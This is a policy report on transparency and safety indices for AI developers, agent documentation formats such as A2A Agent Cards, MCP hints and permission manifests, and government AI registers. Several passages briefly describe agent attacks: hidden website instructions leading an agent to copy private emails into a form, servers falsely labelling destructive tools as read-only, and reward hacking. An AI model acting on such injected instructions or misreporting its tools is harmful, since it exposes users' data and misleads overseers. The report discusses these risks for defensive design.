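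The researchers asked 23 companies to write a report answering all 100 questions, and seven agreed. One of the others said it didn't consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. The researchers wrote the reports for six of the others, then sent all 13 companies their provisional scores so they could dispute them.

In their rebuttals, companies corrected, clarified or added to their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by an average of 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished within 15 points of one another, so their order could easily depend on how hard each one argued.

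### Why the average fell from 58 to 41

| Edition | Companies scored | Average | Highest score | Who wrote the reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The researchers |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies, and the researchers for the other six |

In 2025, IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. The average score fell 17 points, partly because some companies became less transparent but mostly for another reason. Stanford HAI's widely read *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) nonetheless reported the fall as a sign that AI companies had become less transparent.

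Only nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, and their average fell by 5 or 6 points. Four companies scored for the first time in 2025 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5 and pulled the overall average down by 8 or 9 points. The remaining 3 points or so come from the absence of five companies that had fairly high scores in 2024. About two-thirds of the overall fall therefore reflects changes in the list of companies.

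Even the difference of 5 or 6 points doesn't come from a like-for-like comparison. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new indicators, adapted 36 old ones and left only 9 unchanged, and they deliberately made several harder to satisfy. They also gathered some of the evidence differently. All nine companies wrote their own reports in 2024, but a year later the researchers had to write the ones for Anthropic and Mistral. The seven companies that wrote their own both times lost only one or two points on average, even though the test was harder. Their individual results varied widely, with IBM gaining 31 points and Meta losing 29.

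The individual answers are better evidence that some companies became more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (fragments of text), and OpenAI disclosed that Microsoft Azure supplied its computing power. Neither company disclosed the same information about its newer model in 2025.

### Points for filling in the form

The rise from 37 to 58 a year earlier is also hard to interpret, even though the indicators were the same. In 2023 the researchers looked for information that companies had already published. In 2024 they asked companies for reports, which they then published, and the companies disclosed new information in these reports on an average of 16.6 indicators each. About half of the points for AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer came from this new information.

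Several companies earned some of those points easily, by clarifying that they didn't use human labour to create training data. But in the reports written for the index, several also told the public for the first time how much computing power they had used to train their main models.

The harder problem is that companies look worse than they are if they decline to write a report. In 2025, the seven companies that wrote their own averaged 54 points, and the six whose reports the researchers wrote averaged 25. To check whether the second group was simply more secretive, Wan and colleagues compared the groups on six indicators for which the evidence has to be public anyway, such as a change log or downloadable model weights. The first group averaged 4.6 out of 6 and the second 3.5. The companies that wrote reports therefore seem to be more open, but not twice as open, and much of the gap in total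 scores probably comes from the reports themselves.

IBM's score of 95 illustrates both effects. Almost all of its answers copy the format of the researchers' examples, so IBM was clearly writing to the marking scheme. But the answers include an estimate that one Granite model cost about $10 million to build, and only one other company, Writer, disclosed such a figure. Gaming a transparency index does little harm if the company does it by publishing useful facts. Gaming is a more serious concern when the score is supposed to measure safety.

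### Grades from experts

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is an attempt to grade safety practice itself. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns for action against catastrophic risks from AI, and it published this fourth edition in July 2026. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies, using public sources and a survey, for 37 indicators in six domains:

- risk assessment
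- current harms
- safety frameworks
- existential safety, meaning plans to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities
- governance and accountability
- information sharing

Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. An A+ is worth 4.3 points and an F is worth 0. Each expert decided how much weight to give the indicators within a domain. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

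The table compares the results with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), published seven months earlier.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) |
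| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) |

This method is far too imprecise to justify scores with two decimal places. A difference of 0.03 lowered OpenAI's letter grade, and the 2026 report gives the company a C in its table but a C+ in its text. Z.ai scored 0.01 higher than Alibaba. If one expert had raised Alibaba from an F to a D− in a single domain, Alibaba's score would have risen by at least 0.017, putting it ahead of Z.ai.

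The domain grades can be puzzling too. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat from its commitment to pause development had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B−. The panel also judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed, so perhaps it gave that more weight than the retreat. Outsiders can't check because the institute keeps individual experts' grades confidential.

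Experts can, however, notice things that yes-or-no questions don't cover. Meta's whistleblowing policy is reasonable as written, but the reviewers marked the company down because it had enforced a non-disparagement agreement. The corresponding indicator in the transparency index measures only whether a company discloses a policy.

The disadvantage is that the grades depend on which experts the institute chooses. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the panellists share the institute's serious concerns about advanced AI. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company that runs careful tests can still disagree with that policy.

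Mistral told Axios that the approach penalises developers of open models, whose customers decide which safety controls to build in. The objection is fair for some indicators. For example, companies get credit for preventing customers from removing safeguards through further training, which is very hard to do once anyone can download the model. But Mistral could have published a safety framework, and it hasn't.

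Eight companies appear in both the 2025 transparency index and the 2026 safety index, and the two indexes rank them in fairly similar orders, with a rank correlation of 0.79 (1 would mean identical orders). DeepSeek's ranks differ the most, at fourth of the eight for transparency and seventh for safety. This agreement is weaker support for either index than it seems, because both rely heavily on what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful.

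### Rating the field instead

A third approach is to rate an industry's progress without grading individual companies. The non-profit Partnership on AI did this in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026). Two staff members reviewed more than 150 documents from 13 providers for four practices: sharing information on how people use models, supporting research on social effects, reporting incidents, and sharing user feedback. They divided these practices into 19 activities (Smith, 2026, *Report on foundation model impacts released*).

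The report's summary rates progress as significant, moderate or limited for two groups, the "practice leaders" and everyone else. The leaders made significant progress on usage information and moderate progress on the other three practices. The rest of the field made limited progress on reporting incidents and moderate progress on research and feedback. On usage information, one of the summary's tables rates the rest of the field as limited and another rates it as moderate, so even ratings on a three-step scale can contain mistakes.

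A company has little reason to game a rating that it shares with several others, but it also has little reason to improve it, and the rating doesn't help someone choose between two of those companies. The approach is more useful for showing policymakers what information is missing. For example, the report concludes that nobody outside the companies knows how common most misuses of their models are.

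### Three agents and two rankings

Even if everyone agrees on the facts, a developer's total score depends on how much weight the cataloguer gives each fact. Suppose three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each sell an agent, and a cataloguer checks what each has published about its agent.

| Indicator | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Describes the agent's guardrails | Yes | Yes | No |
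| Explains how to stop the agent | Yes | No | No |
| Runs a bug bounty | Yes | No | No |
| Publishes safety test results for the agent | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Score with equal weights (25 each)** | **75** | **50** | **25** |
| **Score with test results worth 55 and the others 15 each** | **45** | **70** | **55** |

Alder comes first under equal weighting. The transparency index uses this method, which is easy to defend because nobody has measured how much each disclosure contributes to safety, and a cataloguer who chooses unequal weights can be accused of favouritism.

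With the second set of weights, Alder comes last. This weighting is also reasonable, because the first three indicators show only that Alder has safeguards, and test results are the only evidence here of whether an agent's safeguards work. Developers that disclose selectively also usually leave out what could embarrass them, and a developer could satisfy the first three indicators without publishing any test results.

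If test results make up a share *w* of the total and the other three indicators divide the rest equally, the scores are:

- Alder: 1 − *w*
- Birch: (1 + 2*w*) / 3
- Cedar: *w*

Alder ranks first when *w* is below 40%, second between 40% and 50%, and last above 50%. A cataloguer could in good faith choose a value in any of these ranges, and that choice would determine Alder's rank.

Only the comparison between Birch and Cedar doesn't depend on the weights. Birch has published everything Cedar has and more, so it can't score lower under any weighting. A few comparisons in the real indices come close to this. In the 2025 transparency index, Anthropic scored 46 and OpenAI 35. Anthropic earned 13 points that OpenAI didn't, while OpenAI earned only 2 that Anthropic didn't, so Anthropic would stay ahead under most sensible weightings. Google scored 41 and Amazon 39, but Google earned 10 points that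 Amazon didn't and Amazon earned 8 that Google didn't, so giving slightly more weight to a couple of indicators could change their order.

### Do scores change what companies do?

The Future of Life Institute wants its grades to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". There is reasonable evidence that scoring makes some companies disclose more, but very little evidence that it makes them behave more safely.

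The best evidence is the information that companies released for the transparency index. Security is a good example. Wan and colleagues cite an earlier study of 16 companies that had made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, including one to protect their models from theft. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they were doing so. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies disclosed their security measures, and Wan and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to disclosures made for the index. The two groups of companies are different, so the figures don't measure the size of the effect.

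Grades may also have put pressure on Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) listed ways for companies to raise their scores "with relatively modest effort", and advised Anthropic to publish its full whistleblowing policy. Anthropic had published one by the 2026 edition. But the company may have had other reasons, and new laws in the United States and Europe were also pushing developers to publish more about safety.

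Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at companies, and said their participation "shows that they care". *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) had likewise called the participation of five companies a win for transparency. But answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators, so participation improves a company's grade and is weak evidence that anything else at the company changed.

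The trends are discouraging. Of the eight companies in both recent editions of the safety index, all but Meta scored lower in July 2026 than in December 2025. The institute had added two indicators, on incidents and military use, and a new expert had joined the panel, so these changes may explain some of the decline. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Three of those companies have the highest grades in the index, so any pressure from the grades wasn't enough to make them keep an expensive commitment.

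According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that submitted a report for the index fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but see little benefit in reaching the top, since Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle. If so, a score would mostly affect companies near the bottom, and mostly on items that are easy to disclose.

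Nobody has compared scored companies with similar unscored ones. The ten companies that the researchers contacted but didn't score in 2025 could provide a comparison if someone checked their public documents against the same 100 indicators over several years. The comparison would be flawed, because companies that refuse to take part probably differ from those that agree.

A scored catalogue might at least get more replies from developers. Wan and colleagues scored six companies without reports from them, and two (Anthropic and DeepSeek) responded after seeing their provisional scores. The second AI Agent Index, which had no scores to dispute, got responses from 23% of companies. With only six companies in the first group, the difference in response rates is very weak evidence that scoring increases replies.

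### Designing a score for agents

The most important change from the existing indices would be to score products rather than developers. IBM earned its 95 for what it disclosed about Granite 3.3, a model, but Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop watsonx Orchestrate, IBM's product for building agents. A buyer who took the 95 to mean that IBM's agents were well documented would be wrong about a fairly basic safety feature. A single score for OpenAI would be just as unhelpful, since the company published a detailed system card for ChatGPT Agent and none for its Atlas browser.

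The evidence also has to be about the agent. The transparency index's format, a question with detailed notes, would suit this well. One indicator might be, "Has the developer published results of a prompt-injection test on this product?" The notes could require the success rate, the number of attempts, the agent's permissions during the test, and the date and version. A test of the model alone would not earn the point, and the point should expire when the developer replaces the model.

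ChatGPT Agent would have earned this point at its launch if OpenAI's card included all those details. Claude Code would again be a borderline case. The cataloguers would have to settle such cases in the notes and apply the same ruling to every developer.

A core set of questions should stay fixed for several years. The Future of Life Institute carried over 35 of its 37 indicators from the previous edition, while both the 2025 transparency index and the second AI Agent Index kept only nine questions unchanged. Agents change quickly, so some new questions are unavoidable, but cataloguers can report those separately. When they make an old question stricter, they can apply both versions for one edition, which would show how much of any fall in scores comes from the new wording.

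To limit the reward for filling in forms, cataloguers could score each agent twice, once from public documents and again after the developer replies, and publish both scores. The difference would show how much the reply added. Developers should get no points just for replying, and any information that earns a point should be public so that readers can check it.

Some questions won't apply to every agent. An assistant that can only read a calendar doesn't need a sandbox for running code, and its developer shouldn't lose a point for not describing one. The cataloguers should use the agent's tools and permissions to decide which questions apply, because developers would have an incentive to argue that the difficult ones don't.

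The results could then appear as a grid of agents and indicators, with no total score. Journalists and buyers will still want a ranking, so the website could let them choose their own weights and see how the order changes. The cataloguers could also mark the few pairs, like Birch and Cedar, whose order is the same under any weights.

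## Which documentation formats suit agents?

A grid of agents and indicators would be much easier to fill in if developers documented their agents in the same way. Many formats already exist, but none alone covers what a buyer or cataloguer needs to know about the safety of a finished agent. The most practical remedy is probably a short safety document for each product, which could borrow partly from existing formats.

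### What each format describes

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018, modelled on the sheets that come with electronic components. A datasheet records where data came from, how people collected it and what it is suitable for. A year later, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, which describe a trained model's intended uses and how well it performs under different conditions. System cards are usually longer and also cover the safeguards around a model. Some describe a whole product, as OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Agent does.

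Audit cards and evaluation cards describe a test, including who ran it and how. Reuel and colleagues' evaluation cards trace each score to its source. For example, they trace a reported GPT-5 score of 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, to one version of the benchmark, one subset of its questions and one scoring rule.

Casper and colleagues called the written entries in the first AI Agent Index "agent cards". The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol uses the same name for a file that an agent's operator publishes for other software to read.

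| Format | Subject | Usual author | Main readers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Datasheet | A dataset | The people who made it | People training models |
| Model card | A model | Its developer | People choosing or building on a model |
| System card | A model or product, with its safeguards | Its developer | Safety researchers, regulators, journalists |
| Audit or evaluation card | A test | The tester, or someone compiling results | People deciding how far to trust a result |
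| Index agent card | An agent people can use | Outside researchers | Users, auditors, policymakers |
| A2A Agent Card | An agent that other software can contact | Its operator | Other agents |
| MCP tool description | One tool | The tool's provider | The agent using the tool |
| Permission manifest | A website's rules for agents | The website's owner | Visiting agents |

The first five are mainly for people, who want to know whether an agent is safe enough to use, and the last three are mainly for software, which needs an address, a login method and a list of available functions.

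### What system cards report about agents

Developers have been adding tests of agents to documents that are still mainly about models. *AI Transparency Atlas* compares the documents for five leading models and describes Anthropic's documents for Claude 4.5 as the most detailed at the system level. They cover agentic risks, simulated computer networks for testing cyberattacks, "reward hacking" (gaming a task instead of doing it properly) and the model's welfare. OpenAI's documents for GPT-5 have the most extensive safety evaluations, including attacks by several outside organisations. Only the summary for Claude mentions agentic risks, but the paper summarises each developer's documents in a single sentence, so the other developers may cover them too.

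A model's card is an awkward place to look up a product, though. Anthropic's tests of Claude Code are in the Opus 4.5 card, so a customer would have to find them there, look elsewhere for the rest of the safety information, and work out whether all the sources describe the same version. Even a card for a single product, such as ChatGPT Agent's, can soon become outdated when the product's models change.

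### 947 section names

Developers also organise their documents differently. *AI Transparency Atlas* found 947 different section names across the five leading models' documents and its 100 model cards from Hugging Face, or about nine per document. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 names, evaluation under 52, training under 38 and licences under eight.

These figures probably exaggerate the difficulty for a human reader, who can see that "Usage" and "How to use" mean the same thing. Some of the variety also reflects differences in content, and most of the documents came from a site where anyone can upload a model. The inconsistency matters more to someone using a program to compare hundreds of documents, because a search for a section called "Limitations" could miss the same information under another heading.

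Language models have made that problem less serious. The same study used three of them to search for and score the documentation of 50 models, for less than $3 in total. A language model can find a test result under an unusual heading, but it can't find one that the developer left out.

*AI Transparency Atlas* proposes a common core of 20 to 30 fields, published both on a web page and in a machine-readable format. This would help, but a format for models won't be enough for agents. The paper's own scoring table has 36 items (the text gives the number as 23), from training data to child safety, and none of them covers an agent's tools, permissions or approval steps.

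### The A2A Agent Card

The A2A Agent Card is the closest thing agents have to a standard self-description. Google released the A2A protocol in April 2025 and transferred it to the Linux Foundation that June. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) dates the final text of version 1.0 to 12 March 2026 and reports more than 150 supporting organisations.

An operator publishes the agent card at a fixed place on its website, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`, so that other agents can find it. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines 14 fields for the card, eight of them required. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* includes a sample card for a fictional route-planning agent.

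| Field | In the sample card | What another agent uses it for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `name`, `description`, `version` | A route planner, version 1.2.0 | Identifying the agent |
| `provider` | Example Geo Services Inc. | Identifying the company |
| `supportedInterfaces` | Three connection methods, in order of preference | Choosing how and where to send a task |
| `capabilities` | Live updates, notifications, a fuller card for logged-in callers | Deciding how to follow progress |
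| `securitySchemes` | Login through a Google account | Getting the right credentials |
| `defaultInputModes`, `defaultOutputModes` | Text or structured data in, structured data or an image out | Sending and receiving the right formats |
| `skills` | Planning routes around traffic, making custom maps | Deciding which tasks to send |
| `signatures` | One digital signature | Checking that nobody has altered the card |

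Suppose a personal assistant needs a driving route that avoids tolls. Its software fetches the card and checks the signature. The assistant reads the two skills, each of which has an identifier, a name, a description, tags and a few example requests, and chooses the route planner. It obtains a login credential separately, because the card lists the login method but contains no passwords. Finally, it sends the request and credential by the first connection method on the list that it can use.

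The skills on the card are closer to advertising than to documentation, although they look more like documentation than any other part of the card. Google Cloud describes a skill as something the agent "is likely to succeed at", but there is no field for a success rate. Ghumare compares the example requests to product copy because other agents read them when deciding where to send work.

The card has no fields for the agent's model, tools, permissions, safety tests or incidents. Its designers left out tools so that agents from different companies could cooperate without revealing their internal workings. The protocol lets an agent pause a task to ask for authorisation, for instance before a destructive action. But the card has no field for which actions cause a pause, so a caller may not learn whether an action needs authorisation until the agent either pauses or carries it out.

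### What a signature proves

To sign a card, the operator removes the signature field and certain default values, puts the remaining fields in a fixed order and strips out unnecessary spaces. Two programs that start from the same card therefore produce identical text. The operator computes a signature from that text with a secret key. A caller prepares the text the same way and checks the signature with the matching public key. If someone has changed the address for sending tasks, the check fails.

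A valid signature shows that the holder of the key signed this exact card, but not that the holder is trustworthy, since a fraudster can write a card and sign it with a new key. In the second part of the guide, Ghumare therefore separates checking the signature from deciding whether to trust the organisation behind it.

Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, point out that a genuine, correctly signed card may still contain deceptive claims about what an agent can do. If a reputable travel company wrote in its card's description that its agent never pays without permission, the signature would show that the company made the promise. A customer whose agent paid anyway could use the signed card as evidence against the company, but could not have learned from it beforehand how the agent behaves.

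### How many agents have a card?

Few public websites have an Agent Card so far. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues checked 36.1 million domains and found 310 valid cards, about one for every 116,000 domains. Lane (2026), in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, checked a group more likely to have them, 22,341 web hosts from a catalogue of companies that let other software connect to their services, and found cards from 65 providers. Fifteen of those cards were at an address the protocol dropped in 2025, where up-to-date software won't look.

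Both counts leave out cards on private company networks. That could be a large omission, because all six agents in the Index that support A2A are business platforms.

Lane also noticed that some companies publish a card without using A2A to communicate. The card from Pydantic, a software company, leads to an MCP server instead. Lane's explanation is that companies want a standard way to describe an agent, and the card is the only well-known one. If so, there may be some demand for a broader format.

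### Descriptions of single tools

MCP works at a lower level. A server gives an agent a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it accepts. Since March 2025, the server has also been able to attach four hints about what a tool does (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

| Hint | Question | Assumed answer if the hint is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave everything unchanged? | No |
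| `destructiveHint` | Could it delete or overwrite something? | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No |
| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with anything outside a closed system? | Yes |

An agent's software might let it search a calendar without asking but request confirmation before it deletes a file. If a provider leaves out the hints about what a tool does, the software is supposed to make cautious assumptions, so the tool should trigger more confirmation requests. This is sensible because it gives providers a reason to include the hints, whereas a developer that publishes no safety results usually loses nothing. In practice, many servers have no hints, and not all agents apply the cautious assumptions.

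The hints are also unverified. A server can label a tool read-only and still delete the user's files, so the protocol requires agents to distrust hints from servers they don't already trust. The blog recommends sandboxing or network controls wherever someone needs a guarantee.

Even accurate hints can omit the main danger, which often comes from combining tools. Willison calls one combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. A ticket-buying agent might search the user's inbox for a booking reference, read a travel website and fill in a form. Even if every tool's description is correct, a hidden instruction on the website might lead the agent to copy private emails into the form.

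In March 2026 there were five proposals for new hints or related features, including one from GitHub and OpenAI on trust and sensitive data. Some would help an agent's software notice when a session has all three parts of the trifecta. The protocol's next version came out on 28 July, and Model Context Protocol (2026) lists no changes to the hints. Businesses want more hints, while developers of highly autonomous agents tend to find confirmation requests annoying and rely on sandboxes.

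### Permission manifests for websites

A website's owner, rather than an agent's developer, writes a permission manifest. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a file called `agent-permissions.json` that would set rules for clicking and form-filling, roughly as robots.txt does for crawling. The file goes in the same `.well-known` folder as an Agent Card, and an individual page can link to its own version.

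The file has four parts. The first records the file's author, format version and last update. The second has rules that allow or forbid actions, such as clicking or submitting, on particular buttons, links or forms. A rule can also set conditions, such as letting an agent press "Post" ten times an hour or follow links only after a person agrees. The third part has instructions in ordinary language, such as to add "_bot" to the username of any account an agent creates. The fourth lists more direct ways for software to connect, including A2A and MCP.

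A railway company could use such a file to let agents check seats but require a person to confirm each purchase. This control is much more precise than robots.txt, and it would give shops an alternative to blocking every agent they detect. The agent's browser software can enforce the rules about buttons and forms by refusing to make a forbidden click. Rules in ordinary language are less reliable because the model has to interpret them, and a malicious site could use them for prompt injection.

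The website can't enforce any of this through the file. Marro and colleagues left enforcement out to keep the format simple enough for small sites. They expect many agents to comply if doing so makes them less likely to be blocked. They have also written software to read and generate the files. Sites that depend on advertising have less reason to adopt the format, since even agents that comply don't look at adverts.

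A catalogue could usefully record whether an agent reads and obeys manifests, but the agent's developer would have to document this elsewhere, because a manifest contains no information about any particular agent.

### A minimum safety document for an agent

A developer could fit the most important facts about an agent on one page. The table shows six items, with invented entries for a ticket-buying agent.

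| Item | Invented entry | Where this information appears now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version | Agent 2.3, running on model M4, checked 1 December 2026 | A2A cards (agent version only); system cards and the Index (model, at one date) |
| Tools | Web browser, inbox search, card payments | The Index; MCP tool lists, one server at a time; some system cards |
| Permissions | Reads email but can't send it; spends up to £100 per trip | The Index and some system cards, in part; MCP hints, in part |
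| Default approvals | Asks before every payment; users can turn this off | The Index; some system cards |
| Tests of the assembled agent | Hidden instructions caused a wrong purchase in 6 of 200 attempts, with approvals off | A few system cards; audit and evaluation cards could hold the details |
| Incidents | Bought duplicate tickets for 14 customers in October; fixed in version 2.3 | The Index |

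Datasheets and ordinary model cards cover almost none of this, because they describe the datasets and models used to build an agent rather than the agent itself. The second edition of the Index covers the most, but its researchers had to gather the information as outsiders and often found none.

Every other item depends on the version. A refusal rate, for example, means little without the name of the model, and the developer should mark the rate as out of date when the model changes. As a small precedent, MCP has required servers since July 2026 to specify how long an agent may reuse a list of tools before fetching a new one.

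Tools and permissions need separate entries because the same tool can be harmless or dangerous depending on its permissions. A browser with no saved logins can do much less damage than one that is signed in to the user's bank. Readers also need the complete list of tools in one place, or they can't spot dangerous combinations like the one Willison describes.

The approvals entry should give both the default and the loosest available setting, since either alone would mislead someone buying an agent like HubSpot's Breeze. Stating the default also partly commits the developer to it, since customers could see when the developer changed it.

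Tests have to cover the assembled agent, including its scaffolding. Besides the success rate and the number of attempts, the entry should give the type of attack, whether approvals were on, and who ran the test. The 3% in the invented example could be alarming or acceptable, depending on whether a person would normally have approved the purchase. Developers should also be able to enter "not tested" or "tested, results confidential", since either is more informative than a blank that cataloguers now have to label "None found".

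The page should list incidents because tests miss some weaknesses, and because a developer may wrongly believe it has fixed one, as happened with Comet. The list needs updating long after launch. Developers also have an incentive to leave incidents out, so cataloguers would still have to check the list against outside reports.

The document can link to the model's system card for training data and tests of catastrophic risk rather than repeat them. Performance scores can also stay elsewhere. They are useful to buyers, but they could make a page about safety look more complete than it is.

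### Who would fill it in?

For an agent like ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI controls nearly everything the document describes. Agents on business platforms are harder to document because customers can change them. HubSpot could complete the document for its ready-made agents as they are when a customer first switches them on. A customer who connected a new database would then have to revise the entries for tools and permissions, and HubSpot's test results would no longer fully apply. The document would show where HubSpot's testing stops, though it wouldn't solve the problem of divided control.

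Developers may ignore another documentation form. Reuel and colleagues note that people haven't widely adopted documentation they must complete by hand, and that most reporting formats are still only proposals. When they compared existing benchmark documentation with their own list of fields, the median benchmark had only 10.7% of them. They therefore designed evaluation cards to draw on existing records and to be useful even when incomplete.

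The same approach would work for much of an agent's safety document. The software that runs an agent already has to store its version, tools, permissions and approval settings, so it could produce the first four entries automatically and update them whenever a setting changed. People would have to write only the entries on tests and incidents, which developers have the most reason to avoid, whatever the format.

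Developers could publish it through the existing A2A Agent Card. The card has a field for a link to further documentation, and the protocol allows extensions that carry additional data. An operator could put the first four entries in an extension, where the card's signature would cover them, and use the link for the rest.

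## Could public registers of AI systems cover agents?

Developers can ignore a voluntary document, so several governments require organisations to list their AI systems in a public register. Most of these registers are broad enough to include agents, and the American one already lists a few. But none has a separate field for an agent's tools or permissions, and entries often come from the public body that uses a system rather than the company that makes it.

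### Five registers

| Register | Who files | What an entry describes | Safety fields | What the public can see | Entries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU database for high-risk AI | Providers, and public bodies that use the systems | A system, and each public body's use of it | Declaration of conformity, instructions, summaries of impact assessments | Most entries, but not those for policing and migration | None yet |
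| US federal inventories | Federal agencies | A use of AI | Nine, for deployed high-impact uses only | Most entries | 3,611 for 2025 |
| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Central government departments and some of their agencies | A tool | Human review, appeals, risks | Most entries | 33 in January 2025 |
| Dutch algorithm register | Public bodies, largely by choice | An algorithm | Human intervention, risk management, impact assessments | All entries | About 1,000 in 2025 |
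| Chinese filings | Companies offering certain services to the public | An algorithm or a generative AI service | Security self-assessment | Names and basic details | 302 generative AI services at the end of 2024, plus thousands of algorithms |

The EU's register is required by law but not yet open. Article 49 of the AI Act requires companies to register most stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used to decide who gets a job or a welfare benefit, before selling them or putting them into use. Henning (2026), in *EU’s high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, reports that the European Commission won't open the database until the second half of 2027.

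The start dates of the wider rules have moved too. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, the European Parliament passed a package of amendments on 16 June 2026 and the Council of the EU adopted it on 29 June. The law firm Pinsent Masons gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. But the amendments did not postpone the article on registration. Henning notes that companies could therefore arguably still have had to register by 2 August 2026, even though the database didn't exist.

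The Commission also wanted to end registration for systems that fall into a high-risk category but that the provider considers exempt, for example because they do only a narrow preparatory task (Cooley). Parliament and the Council kept the requirement (Pinsent Masons). This matters for agents because a company could easily claim that its agent only prepares decisions and doesn't make them. Under the final law, outsiders will at least be able to find most of the companies that make this claim.

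The UK's standard is government policy rather than law. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or deal directly with the public. The government made it compulsory for central departments in February 2024, but almost a year later Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records. The standard's fields suit agents better than those of most registers, because departments have to explain what a person reviews, how often staff use the tool and how someone can appeal.

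The best check on completeness comes from the Netherlands, where the Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations in 2024 which AI systems they were using or trying out. They named 433, and 5% of these were in the public register. That is very low, even though registration wasn't a legal duty and some of the systems were experiments that nobody would expect to find there. The auditors also found that the organisations hadn't assessed the risks of more than half the systems.

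China puts the duty to register on companies. A provider of algorithms or generative AI that could influence public opinion must file with the internet regulator, while a company that builds an app on someone else's approved model usually goes through a lighter local registration. The accompanying standard sets numerical targets, including that a model refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse. This is stricter than anything in the other four registers, but it tests only what a model writes, so an agent that passes could still delete the wrong file. The regulator doesn't publish the test results.

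### How complete are the American inventories?

The American inventories deserve the closest look because they are large, recent and easy to download. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), lists 23 general fields for each AI use, such as the problem it addresses, its outputs, its vendor and whether it involves personal data. Agencies report nine more fields for uses that are high-impact and fully deployed. These cover testing before launch, an impact assessment, possible effects, independent review, monitoring, staff training, a fail-safe, appeals and consultation.

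Seven of the nine are multiple-choice questions. An agency can therefore state that it tested a system without giving the method or the result.

The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't file these inventories, and other agencies can leave out national security systems and most basic research. Agencies can also withhold a use from the public version on the same grounds they could use to refuse a freedom-of-information request. OMB doesn't let them withhold information for reasons such as hiding inefficiency or avoiding embarrassment, and it tells them to withhold only the sensitive details where they can.

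Even basic figures on federal AI use differ between sources. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, up 105% in a year. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports 41 agencies and growth of 69%. Much of the difference in growth comes from the starting totals, which are 1,757 uses in the first account and about 2,130 in the second.

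Neither figure measures how much more AI the government is using. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop that this reflected a change in the agency's reporting rather than in its activities (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). NASA accounts for over a quarter of the total increase on Brookings' figures.

After a government shutdown, the administration moved the publication deadline from 2 December 2025 to 28 January 2026, and some filings were still late. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) gives 10 February as its first release date, with revised files in April and May. Blank fields are a bigger problem than this two-week delay, which is minor for an annual list.

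Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some required risk information. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent reconstruction of OMB's file, reports that for any given safeguard, about 71% of all 445 high-impact uses have no entry. It lists an established appeal process for only 16.

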